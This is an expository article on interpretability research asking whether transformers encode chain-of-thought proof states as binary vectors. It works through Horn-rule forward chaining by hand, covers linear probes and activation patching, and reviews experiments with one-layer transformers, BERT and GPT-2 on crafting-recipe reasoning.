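# Whether transformers store proof and planning states as binary values during chain-of-thought reasoning

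## What a binary-valued reasoning state is and how one would detect it

A binary-valued reasoning state is a list of bits that records a partly finished piece of reasoning. Each bit stands for one proposition or subgoal, and is 1 if the reasoner has established it and 0 if not. Classical theorem provers and planning programs keep such lists in memory, at addresses their programmers chose. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, instead has long vectors of real numbers, and training determines what they represent. A transformer that works through a problem step by step must still keep track of what it has derived and what it has left to do, and one hypothesis is that it stores this information as bits.

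### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new vector for every token position. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers, and its hidden states have 768 coordinates.

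Layers work by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the hidden state after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the sum of the first two terms. Attn is attention, the operation that moves information between positions. Each position computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, and the better one position's query matches another position's key, the larger the share of that other position's value vector that flows in. Attention in these language models looks only backwards, at earlier tokens and the current one. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a small network with a nonlinear step in the middle, which works on each position by itself. Because each layer adds to what was there, something that an early layer has written can stay in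 the hidden state for later layers to use. It can also stay there without any later layer using it.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Chain of thought is text that a model produces in this way before its answer, so that it can attend to its own intermediate steps.

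### Horn rules, proof states and planning states

The simplest test cases come from propositional Horn logic. A Horn rule has the form "if P and Q, then R", with one or more premises and a positive conclusion. *Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with crafting recipes from the video game Minecraft. A sheep gives wool, wool gives string, a log gives a stick, and string and a stick together give a fishing rod. The player starts with a sheep and a log, and the task is to find everything the player can make.

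Forward chaining solves it by applying every applicable rule to the known facts, repeatedly, until nothing new follows. The set of propositions derived at any point is the proof state. With the items in the fixed order sheep, wool, string, log, stick, fishing rod, each set becomes a vector of six bits:

| Rounds of forward chaining | Proof state as a set | As bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | sheep, log | 100100 |
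| 1 | sheep, wool, log, stick | 110110 |
| 2 | sheep, wool, string, log, stick | 111110 |
| 3 | all six items | 111111 |

A rule becomes a pair of bit vectors (α, β), one for the premises and one for the conclusion. The fishing rod recipe is (001010, 000001). One round of forward chaining on a state s is then

Apply(s) = s ∨ ⋁{β : (α, β) is a rule and α ⊆ s}

where ∨ is OR, taken bit by bit, and α ⊆ s means that every premise of the rule is on in s. Take the second round, which starts from 110110. The wool and stick recipes apply again but add nothing. The string recipe needs 010000, finds it, and switches on the third bit. The fishing rod recipe needs the third and fifth bits, and the third was still off when the round began, so the rod has to wait.

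Xue and colleagues prove that forward chaining produced a sequence of states exactly when the sequence has three properties: no bit changes from 1 to 0, every rule whose premises hold takes effect in the next state, and a bit changes from 0 to 1 only if an applicable rule sets it. A written chain of thought usually takes more steps because it derives one item per sentence. From 100100, it might make the stick first, reaching 100110, and then make the wool. Anyone who labels a model's hidden states with proof states has to decide which of these sequences the labels should follow.

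A planning state holds more than a proof state. It records which steps the goal needs, which are done, and which could come next. Suppose the player wants only string. With the steps ordered wool, string, stick, fishing rod, the needed steps are 1100 and the done steps are 0000. The possible next steps are 1010, because the player has the ingredients for wool and stick. A planner that picks a step both needed and possible picks wool. The done steps are then 1000 and the possible next steps are 0110, so the planner picks string. Unlike in a proof state, some bits switch off, as wool's does in the possible next steps once the player has it.

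Six bits can distinguish 64 proof states. A one-hot code, which has one coordinate for each possible state and turns on exactly one at a time, would need 64 coordinates. For 30 propositions, it would need more than a billion coordinates, compared with 30 bits. This compactness makes bits a natural guess for how a model stores proof states, but it isn't evidence about what training produces.

### Four claims about one bit

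A researcher might suspect that a model, midway through the crafting problem, has stored the fact that string is available. This suspicion can mean four different things.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Some classifier can tell from the hidden state whether string is available | A probe's accuracy on new hidden states |
| Linearly separable | The two cases lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary in activation space | A linear probe's accuracy on new hidden states |
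| Two-valued | Along some direction the activation sits near one of two levels and rarely in between | The distribution of activations along that direction |
| Causally used | Changing the encoding changes the later steps in the way that "string is available" predicts | An intervention on the hidden state |

A probe is a classifier trained on a frozen model's hidden states. The researcher runs the model on many problems, saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, and labels each state by whether string was available. The researcher then trains the classifier on some of these states and tests it on the rest. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), like many other papers, uses the final token's hidden state, because attention lets that position draw on everything before it. For reasoning in text, *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought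 Reasoning* (2026) uses the hidden state at the end of each written step, with true-or-false labels for PrOntoQA, a set of deduction problems.

If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains the information in some form, but a powerful probe may have done some of the reasoning itself. In an extreme case, a large neural network used as a probe could read the premises off the hidden state and derive the string from them. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) keeps its probes linear for this reason, since a more expressive classifier could combine features through extra computation and make information look available at an earlier layer than it is. Experimenters also use controls to check for this problem, such as probing a network with random weights.

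A linear probe computes a single score, z = w·h + b, where h is the hidden state and the vector w and number b are learned in training. The points where z = 0 form a flat boundary, or hyperplane, perpendicular to w. Logistic regression, the most common version, turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and predicts "yes" when z is above 0. A proof state of six propositions has six such scores. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed linear probes as a measure of linear separability at each layer, and noted that fitting them is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum.

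Whether a proposition is linearly separable depends on how one words it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues probed a small GPT trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99% in a middle layer. Both labels describe the same board, but working out a stone's colour from its ownership requires an "exclusive or" of whose stone it is and whose turn it is, which no linear boundary can compute. A failed linear probe may therefore mean only that the researcher tested for the wrong binary variable.

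### The gap between separable and two-valued

A linear probe can score 100% whether the model's code is graded or two-valued. In one hypothetical model, over thousands of problems, the score z ranges from 0.5 to 4 when string is available and from −4 to −0.5 when it is not. A threshold at 0 classifies every case correctly, but the code is graded, since a true case at 0.6 is much closer to a false case at −0.6 than to a true case at 3.9. In a second hypothetical model, z is between 0.95 and 1.05 for every true case and between −0.05 and 0.05 for every false case. A threshold at 0.5 also classifies every case correctly, but this code is two-valued.

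The two levels can be any two numbers, since the readings can be shifted and rescaled. A state counts as two-valued when the spread within each group is small compared with the distance between the groups. *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that linear classification accuracy does not measure how far apart two clusters are, and adds a separate measure of cluster distance. Bao and colleagues use the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, in their case to choose which layer to probe. If the two imaginary models have equally many true and false cases, evenly spread over their ranges, that ratio is about 5 in the graded model and 300 in the two-valued one. Any precise cut-off between those figures would be arbitrary, but the two models are easy to tell apart on a histogram.

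The graded example has a gap between "off" and "on" that graded values need not have, since its active values are never below 0.5. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), on codes with more features than dimensions, shows that if any positive amplitude counts as "on", an "on" state can be arbitrarily close to an "off" state, so no gap separates them. The question of separating the two is therefore well posed only when active values have a positive floor.

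The histogram should plot the probe's raw scores, before they are thresholded or converted to probabilities. Bao and colleagues define a binary probe as one that returns either a label, −1 or 1, or a probability. A probe trained on yes-or-no labels will give yes-or-no answers however the model encodes the state. Probabilities can also look binary when the scores are graded. In the graded model, logistic regression with the weights as given turns a score of 0.5 into a probability of 0.62 and a score of 4 into 0.98. Multiplying w and b by ten leaves the boundary unchanged but raises those probabilities to 0.993 and practically 1. When the data are perfectly separable, larger weights always lower the training loss, so only a penalty on large weights stops the fit from pushing every output towards 0 or 1.

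The readings should also come from hidden states that were not used to fit the probe. With 768 coordinates and 500 examples, there is usually a direction along which all 500 readings are exactly 0 or 1 and match the labels, even if the labels are random. A probe can also make a binary state look graded if its direction mixes the bit with a graded quantity that correlates with it. The readings then spread out, although a cleaner direction exists nearby.

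Quigley (2026), in *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations*, treats the existence of such a direction as a problem in linear algebra. If the vectors are the columns of a matrix, a yes-or-no predicate has an exact affine readout (a linear function plus a constant that returns precisely 0 or 1) when its row of 0s and 1s is a linear combination of the matrix's rows and a row of 1s. In GloVe and word2vec, two older collections of word vectors, Quigley found that most predicates were strictly separable but none had an exact readout. Supervised training for exact readout achieved it, to numerical precision, in every dimension large enough to allow it. At the original dimension, vectors trained under that constraint kept 98–99% of their variance for one set of predicates and 80–83% for another. A two-valued code was therefore possible, but ordinary training had not produced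 it. The result doesn't settle whether transformers store binary values, because word vectors are not reasoning states and exactness is a stricter standard than being near two levels. It does show that most predicates in real data can be separable without any of them having an exact two-valued readout.

Reasoning rules have to combine propositions, so it matters whether readouts are exact or only separable. As Quigley notes, AND, OR and NOT can act directly on the truth values that exact readouts return, whereas readouts that are only separable must first be thresholded. In the two-valued model, the fishing rod recipe can compute AND by adding the readings for string and stick. The sum is at least 1.9 if both are true and at most 1.1 if only one is, so a threshold of 1.5 separates the two cases. In the graded model, two true readings can add up to as little as 1, while a true reading of 4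 and a false one of −0.5 add up to 3.5, so no threshold on the sum works. The network would first have to convert each reading to a truth value, which its MLPs can do, but this would have to happen at every step.

Researchers in this field usually expect features to take graded values. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares features to sliders that a model sets higher or lower along a direction for each input. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) tested binary features in sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a hidden state into a small number of active features, by allowing each feature only the values 0 and 1. The features became easier to interpret, but this advantage disappeared once the scores accounted for how often features fired. Reconstruction of the original activations also got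 worse, so the continuous variation had carried information. Binary values in such a tool's output are not evidence that the model itself stores binary values, because the tool imposes them.

### Testing whether the model uses the bit

Even a perfectly clean bit may play no role in the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues point out that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses, and a probe can decode these as easily as anything else. Testing whether the model uses the bit requires an intervention.

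The standard technique is activation patching, also called interchange intervention or causal tracing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations stored from a run on a different input, and observing the effect on the output. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. The source prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and the target prompt "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that hidden state was enough to cause the change. If it stays at "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

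To test a single bit, one replaces only the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's direction:

h_new = h_target + ((w·h_source − w·h_target) / ‖w‖²) w

This patch gives the target run the source run's value for string and leaves everything orthogonal to w unchanged. Suppose the source player has a sheep and a log, and the target player has only a log. If w carries "string is available", the patched model should make the fishing rod, since it already has a stick, but it should not start to list wool as available. If it does, the patch has probably transferred more than one bit, which can easily happen when nearly every problem with string also has wool. Problems that give the player string at the start would break that correlation.

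*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, lists among the main risks of patching that changing one variable can also change others correlated with it. It adds that the patched state may be unlike any the model normally produces, that several circuits may do the same job, and that an explanation may hold only on a narrow dataset. Redundant circuits weaken negative results in particular. Amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, removes the component along w and checks whether the model's behaviour suffers. Damage suggests that the information mattered, but a lack of damage may mean either that it did not matter or that the model had a second copy.

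Three of the four claims are ordered by strength, since a two-valued code is separable and a separable code is decodable. Causal use is a separate property, which a graded code can have and a two-valued code can lack. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that separability does not guarantee a consistent direction along which one can manipulate the concept. Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes combinations of model and task in which adding a vector to the activations steers the output, although the logit lens, which reads a hidden state through the model's own output vocabulary, fails to recover the answer. A successful patch also does not show whether the code is graded or two-valued, because a graded value followed by a threshold produces the same all-or-nothing behaviour as a switch.

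### States in activations and states in text

When a model writes "I have wool, and so I can create string", it records part of its proof state in the text. This record is binary because a sentence is either in the text or not. The activations need not contain a matching record. Attention can look up the sentence whenever a rule requires string, so the model could reason correctly without any single hidden state that stores the whole proof state as bits.

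Each transformer layer reads the output of the layer below it, at the current position and earlier ones. Higher layers at later positions can therefore use a result computed in an upper layer, but the result can reach the bottom layer only as a token written in the chain of thought.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines CODI, a model that reasons through six vectors instead of written steps. On a two-hop arithmetic task with intermediate values from 0 to 49, linear probes could decode the intermediate value throughout the six vectors (chance accuracy is 2%). Since there are no written steps, the state can only be in the activations. But it has 50 possible values, so decoding it is not evidence of a binary code.

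*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes hidden states from the tokens of a chain of thought and patches them, one at a time, into a run in which the same model answers directly. On average, 17% of the states recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. A single hidden state can therefore sometimes carry enough information for the model to answer without the written steps. That information could be a record of the reasoning, but it could equally be the answer itself.

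To tell the written record apart from the one in the hidden state, an experimenter has to edit one and hold the other fixed. They can delete the sentence about string and keep the hidden state at the last position unchanged, or flip the string bit in that hidden state and keep the sentence. If flipping the bit has no effect, the model may not use it, or it may have taken the information from the sentence instead.

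## A one-layer transformer that reasons on bit vectors

Xue and colleagues wrote down the weights of a transformer that does forward chaining on bits, which proves that such weights exist. The transformer has one layer and one attention head, and is small enough to work through by hand. They then trained transformers of the same size on the same task. The trained models provide some evidence about whether training finds such weights, but less than their accuracy suggests.

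Each pass through the layer carries out one round of forward chaining. The new proof state is then added to the input and the layer runs again, so repeated passes make up for the missing layers. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) explains why a shallow model needs this loop. A rule cannot fire until its premises have been derived, so if each layer can do only one lookup, the number of layers has to grow in proportion to the length of the derivation. The fishing rod takes three rounds, so it needs either three layers in a single pass or three passes through one layer.

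### Rules and states in one format

The input is a matrix with one row for each rule and a last row for the current state. With n propositions, each row has 2n coordinates. A rule's premises α fill the first n and its conclusion β fills the last n. The state s is written as (0, s), with n zeros first, so it acts as a rule that always applies because it has no premises, and whose conclusion is everything known so far.

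After each round, the model's output becomes a new row (0, s) at the bottom of the matrix, and the earlier state rows stay in place. These rows serve as the construction's chain of thought, with one complete bit vector for each round.

The recipes from the Minecraft example become A→B, B→C, D→E and C∧E→F, where A is sheep, B wool, C string, D log, E stick and F fishing rod. The first state is again 100100.

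### One round by hand

The attention head first finds the rules whose premises all hold by computing (s − 1)·α, where 1 is a vector of ones. The vector s − 1 is 0 at every proposition in the state and −1 at every other, so the product equals minus the number of missing premises. It is 0 when all the premises hold and −1 or lower otherwise.

Attention can compute this product directly. The query at the last row copies out s and subtracts 1 from each coordinate, using a constant bias. The key at each row copies out that row's premises and multiplies them by a large number λ. Query times key is then λ(s − 1)·α, and from state 100100 the five rows score as follows:

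| Row | Premises α | Conclusion β | (s − 1)·α | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 100000 | 010000 | 0 | 0 |
| B→C | 010000 | 001000 | −1 | −λ |
| D→E | 000100 | 000010 | 0 | 0 |
| C∧E→F | 001010 | 000001 | −2 | −2λ |
| State | 000000 | 100100 | 0 | 0 |

Softmax, the function that turns scores into shares of attention, gives each row a share proportional to e raised to its score. The wool recipe, the stick recipe and the state each score 0, so each contributes 1 to the total. With λ = 10, the string recipe contributes 0.000045 and the fishing rod recipe about two billionths. The three rows that score 0 therefore each get almost exactly a third of the attention, and the head in effect averages the rows that apply.

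Attention averages the second half of each applicable row, multiplied by another constant, μ. If k rows apply, the output is μ/k times the sum of their conclusions. Here k = 3, so with μ = 3 the output is 010000 + 000010 + 100100 = 110110. The layer then adds its input back in, which contributes the old state 100100 a second time and gives (2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0).

Forward chaining needs a logical OR here, but the layer produces a count. Each coordinate holds the number of applicable rows that support its proposition, plus one if the proposition was already in the state. The OR is true exactly when this count is at least 1, so applying a threshold recovers it.

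The feedforward block (the MLP) applies that threshold to each coordinate x separately. It sends everything up to 1/3 to 0 and everything from 2/3 upwards to 1, with the straight line 3x − 1 in between. A network of this kind computes a continuous function, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1, and the proof has to show that no coordinate ever lands on the slope. Four hidden units for each coordinate are enough. One choice is

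x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. The leading x is the layer's input added back in, the next two terms cancel it, and the last two draw the slope. Applied to (2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0), this clamp gives 110110, the state with sheep, wool, log and stick.

Two more passes finish the problem. The table again lets each applicable row count once:

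| Round | State before | Rows scoring 0 | Before the clamp | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100100 | 3 | (2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0) | 110110 |
| 2 | 110110 | 5 | (3, 3, 1, 3, 3, 0) | 111110 |
| 3 | 111110 | 7 | (4, 4, 3, 4, 4, 1) | 111111 |

### What the clamp contributes

The next round of reasoning depends on the clamp. Suppose the model fed (2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0) back in as the state without clamping it. The wool recipe, which needs a sheep, would score λ(2 − 1) = λ, and so would the stick recipe. The string recipe, whose premise has just become true, would score 0. With λ = 10, the wool and stick recipes would share nearly all the attention, and the string recipe would get about 0.002% of it. The model would keep deriving wool and sticks and never derive string.

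Counts would also break the test for missing premises. If a player had two sheep and no string, a hypothetical recipe that needs a sheep and string would score λ[(2 − 1) + (0 − 1)] = 0, the same as a satisfied rule, because the extra sheep would cancel out the missing string. Clamping prevents this because no coordinate can exceed 1.

The construction thus needs a two-valued state where attention tests the premises, but not everywhere. Between the attention head and the feedforward block, the hidden state holds counts whose sizes depend on μ and on how many rules support each proposition. A linear probe there would classify every proposition perfectly with a threshold of 1/2, but a histogram of its readings would show several levels above the threshold. After the feedforward block, the same histogram would show two spikes. So even in a transformer built to reason on bits, whether the code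 is two-valued depends on where in the layer one measures it.

### Why the proof stops at a maximum length

Softmax shares add up to 1, so each applicable row gets less attention when more rows apply. The constant μ has to make up for this, but μ is part of the weights and cannot change with the input. A newly derived proposition that only one rule supports receives μ/k before the clamp. With μ = 3 this works only while k is small:

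| Rows scoring 0 (k) | New proposition before the clamp | After the clamp |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0 |

This happens in the second round of the crafting problem, where five rows score 0 and string gets 0.8, which is no longer a bit. Raising μ to 5 is enough for this problem, because in the last round seven rows score 0 and the fishing rod gets 5/7, or about 0.71. Propositions already in the state are safe either way, since the old state is added back at full strength.

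Like large rule sets, long derivations use up the allowance. Each round adds a state row, which always scores 0 because it has no premises that could be unmet.

Raising μ also amplifies the attention that leaks to rules that don't apply, since softmax never gives a row exactly zero attention. In an input of 100 rows, up to 99 such rules could each receive a share of up to e^(−λ). Multiplying by μ = 100 gives a total of up to 9,900·e^(−λ), and keeping this below 1/3 takes a λ of about 10.3. The proof lets both constants grow at least in proportion to the maximum length. By this arithmetic λ could grow more slowly, but the aim was to show that some weights work, not to find the smallest ones.

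Xue and colleagues prove that, for any maximum length N_max above 2, there is a transformer that reproduces forward chaining exactly for every set of rules and every set of starting facts, provided that the number of rules plus the number of rounds stays below N_max. The transformer has one layer, one head, width 2n, and a feedforward block four times as wide. The rules are part of the input, so a single set of weights handles crafting recipes and any other Horn rules over n propositions. But the weights depend on N_max, and in this construction no single set works at every length, because μ/k falls towards 0 as k grows.

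Proofs about softmax transformers often have to deal with this kind of error. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to start from an idealised attention that puts all its weight on the best-scoring rows, convert it to softmax, and keep the errors from softmax and rounding small enough that the model still generates the same tokens. In the crafting model, the clamp at the end of each round removes any error that leaves a 0 below 1/3 and a 1 above 2/3, so errors don't build up from one round to the next.

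### Other codes can do the same job

The theorem shows that bits are sufficient for forward chaining, but a much older result shows that they aren't necessary. Hölldobler, Kalinke and Störr proved in 1999 that for every logic program in a certain class, some recurrent neural network can compute its forward chaining to any desired precision. Their encoding, which *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) describes, represents the whole set of known facts as one real number. Each fact has a position, and a known fact at position i adds 4^(−i) to the total.

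With the six crafting items in positions 1 to 6, a sheep adds 0.25 and a log adds about 0.004, so the starting state is about 0.254. This number determines the set completely because it is the bit vector read as base-4 digits, but only the first bit, for the sheep, is linearly separable. An empty inventory is 0, a log alone is about 0.004, a sheep alone is 0.25 and both together are about 0.254. In that order, the log is absent, present, absent and present, so no single threshold can separate the states with a log from those without one.

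A network could therefore do forward chaining correctly while linear probes for nearly every proposition failed. The 1999 network is built for one particular program, whereas the transformer reads its rules from the input. As *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* reports, Hölldobler and colleagues acknowledged that their theorem gave no practical method for building the network for a given program. Still, the theorem means that correct reasoning alone doesn't show that a model has a separable bit for each proposition.

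### Training one-layer models on bit vectors

Xue and colleagues next tested whether transformers as small as the one in the theorem can learn the task. They cut GPT-2's architecture down to one layer and one attention head. They switched off positional encoding, which marks each row's place in the sequence, because the construction doesn't use it. They kept GPT-2's default feedforward block, which is four times the model's width and happens to match the theorem, and its layer normalisation, which the theorem leaves out. They trained each model for 8,192 steps of 512 examples, about 4.2 million in all, which took about an hour on one graphics card.

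Each problem had 32 rules. Six of them formed a chain over seven propositions:

A→B, A→C, A→D, B∧C→E, C∧D→F, E∧F→G

The letters stood for different positions in the bit vector in different problems. The other 26 rules were random, with each premise and conclusion bit set to 1 with probability 3/n, except that all 26 also required an eighth proposition, H. The only starting fact was A, and nothing in the chain led to H, so none of the 26 could fire. The correct states were always {A}, then {A, B, C, D}, then {A, B, C, D, E, F}, then {A, B, C, D, E, F, G}.

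The models had to carry out one, two or three rounds. A prediction counted as correct only if all n bits were right, and the reported accuracy is the median over five training runs with different random seeds. Models with a width of 2n or more consistently reached high accuracy, even over three rounds. Accuracy began to drop in narrower models. Xue and colleagues conclude that the assumptions in their theory don't restrict learned models much.

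Requiring every bit to be right is a sensible standard because, with 64 propositions, the final state has seven bits on and 57 off, so a model that always output zeros would get 89% of the bits right without doing any reasoning. Even a model that got each bit right 99% of the time would get all 64 right only about 53% of the time, if its errors were independent. High accuracy on whole states therefore means that the models made very few mistakes. The median could stay high even if two of the five runs had failed, so it is a better guide to what a typical run achieves than to how reliably training succeeds.

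### How much the trained models show

The trained models do show that ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights a little at a time to reduce its errors, can find weights good enough for these problems. An existence proof leaves that open, because training might never come near the hand-built weights, with their large constants. The models also had to learn which of 32 rules to apply when 26 of them never fire, which is a substantial task.

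The models' success is evidence that a transformer can learn to compute with a binary code it is given, but not that it would develop one itself. The inputs encoded rules and facts as bit vectors, and the training targets were proof states in the same form. A model trained on English sentences would have to learn its own representation of "I have wool" in its activations, which could be a bit, a graded value or something else.

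The width result has a similar weakness as evidence about the code. Accuracy drops when the model is narrower than 2n, the width used in the construction, but we would expect this drop whatever code the model used. Each input row already has 2n bits, so a narrower model has to compress the rows before using them. Compression could work in principle, because the random rules have only about four premises and three conclusions each, and a network can store a few active items as overlapping directions in a smaller space. The narrow models apparently didn't learn to do this well enough to get every bit right.

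Accuracy also doesn't show what happens inside the layer. Comparing a trained model's weights with the hand-built ones would not be a fair test, because the construction works with many different weights. The first half of the state row contains only zeros, so half of the numbers in the combined query-key matrix are multiplied by zero and, as Xue and colleagues note, can take any values. With 64 propositions, that leaves 8,192 numbers free. A trained model could therefore carry out the same algorithm with very different weights. A better test would be to record activations before and after the feedforward block and check whether it turns counts into bits.

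Layer normalisation is one reason to expect less cleanly binary values. Before the attention step, it rescales each vector to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then applies learned scaling factors. Suppose a state row for 64 propositions, which has 128 coordinates, reaches this step as plain 0s and 1s. Before the learned scaling, A's coordinate becomes 11.3 when A is the only fact, and 4.2 in the final state, which has seven facts. The "off" coordinates stay between −0.25 and 0, so the proposition remains easy to separate, but its "on" value has fallen by more than half. A model could prevent this by using spare coordinates to hold the overall spread constant. Only measurements of the trained models' activations could show whether they did so.

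### The shared chain of rules

All the problems had the same derivation, apart from which position each letter stood for. This leaves several parts of forward chaining largely untested.

In the crafting problem, a correct reasoner has to hold back the fishing rod recipe after the first round, when only one of its two premises holds. The six chained rules never create this situation. When the state is {A}, the premises of the three rules from A all hold, and the other three rules have no premises in the state. In the next round, B∧C and C∧D are complete, while neither E nor F holds. The only half-satisfied rules a model meets are among the random 26, and all of those lack H. They give training some reason to learn a proper AND, since a few of them will usually include A or another derived proposition. But a model could use a cruder test that favours rules with few premises and some overlap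 with the state, and still apply the chained rules correctly.

The number of rows that should receive attention is also fixed. It is four in the first round (three rules and one state), seven in the second, and nine in the third. The theorem's main difficulty, that a single μ must work for every number of applicable rows, therefore hardly arises in these problems. In the hand-built model, μ = 6 would be enough for the whole set. A trained model with an equivalent constant could score perfectly here and fail on a problem where 20 rules fire at once.

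Even so, the models may well have learned something close to the construction rather than shortcuts. Predicting all n bits after every round is demanding, and a model with one layer and one head has limited room for elaborate tricks. Testing them on problems with other chains, more applicable rules, and recipes whose requirements are only partly met would be a simple way to find out.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

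An earlier experiment shows that this worry is realistic. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) also started from a hand-built transformer for Horn rules, in this case the 12-layer version of BERT, an early Google language model. The task was to decide whether one particular proposition could be proved. The problems were written in a fixed English template and had 5 to 30 propositions and up to 120 rules. In the hand-set version, the first layer parses the text and each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining, updating a true-or-false label for every proposition. When implemented, it solved every problem of up to ten rounds.

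They then trained ordinary BERT models on problems sampled in two ways. "Rule-priority" sampling draws facts and rules at random and works out which propositions follow. "Label-priority" sampling first decides which propositions are to be true and then draws facts and rules that agree. Both methods can produce any problem in the set, and the correct algorithm is the same for both. Accuracy, in per cent, depended heavily on whether the test problems came from the same method as the training problems:

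| Trained on | Tested on | No rounds needed | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Random guessing would score 50%. Training on both kinds of problem together didn't fix this. The resulting model did well on new problems from the same mixture, but its score fell to 55.2% at six rounds on a variant of label-priority sampling with more alternative proofs.

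Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to statistical regularities inherent in the logic. Adding a rule cannot make a provable proposition unprovable, so problems with more rules tend to have more provable propositions. In the rule-priority problems, the answer was "true" well over half the time once there were more than 40 rules, so a model can do better than chance by counting rules. One can remove this regularity from the data, but Zhang and colleagues argue that removing all such regularities at once is infeasible.

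Hand-written weights had shown that BERT had enough capacity for the algorithm, and trained models scored nearly perfectly on new problems from the training distribution, but they still had not learned it. The one-layer reasoners have passed the same kinds of test. Xue and colleagues did not report testing them on problems from a different sampling method, which is where BERT failed.

The comparison slightly favours the one-layer models, though. BERT had to produce only a true-or-false answer after all the rounds, which is much easier to guess from surface clues. The one-layer models had to produce the complete state after each round, and counting the rules wouldn't help them do that. If supervision on every intermediate state makes models more likely to learn forward chaining, the result is less informative about language models, which usually learn from text that records only some of the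 steps.

Even for simpler functions, training may not find weights that are known to exist. *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (2025) notes that transformers with freely chosen weights can represent AND, OR and majority, but gradient descent may fail to reach those weights. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites similar work on graph problems, in which researchers showed that suitable parameters existed but had difficulty finding them through training. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra et al., 2026) observes that much of the theory relies on handcrafted weights and that few papers examine whether a model could learn them.

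Existence proofs can still roughly indicate what training will achieve, particularly when their assumptions are close to real models. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* found some evidence for this by training small transformers to imitate a search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. The paper also gives a counterexample, since its theorem covers regular languages but transformers are hard to train on the corresponding tasks. The construction for Horn rules is realistic in its small size and use of softmax, but its inputs are unrealistic.

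Xue and colleagues describe the connection between their theory and large language models as only correlational, and warn against drawing definitive conclusions about large models from small ones. They also fine-tuned full-size GPT-2 models on crafting recipes and fitted linear probes to the hidden states. The recipes were written in English, so the input no longer supplied the proof state as a vector of bits.

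## Reading proof states from GPT-2 after it has reasoned in text

Because the recipes are in English, any record of the proof state in GPT-2's hidden states has to come from the model itself. Xue and colleagues found that linear probes could recover the list of available items from those hidden states, with the best results in the deeper layers. But GPT-2 had already written out the list before the probes were applied, so they could have detected either a stored proof state or a memory of that text.

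### Crafting problems in English

Xue and colleagues took the recipes from a public list and treated them as a graph that links each item to its ingredients. To build a problem, they picked an item at random, such as the fishing rod, and traced its ingredients backwards to get a set of recipes that apply one after another. A prompt combined several of these sets. They drew the player's starting items at random, so the player could never use some of the recipes. In their sample prompt, the player can eventually make a fishing rod from a sheep and a log, but has no brick for a fifth recipe, which makes stone stairs.

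The experiments used three datasets, with derivations of up to one, three or five rounds. Each dataset had 65,536 training prompts and 16,384 test prompts, and was used to fine-tune a separate GPT-2 for 25 epochs. Each model had to continue the prompt with sentences such as "I have Sheep, and so I can create Wool", and stop after "I cannot create any other items." All three models scored above 85% on their test prompts.

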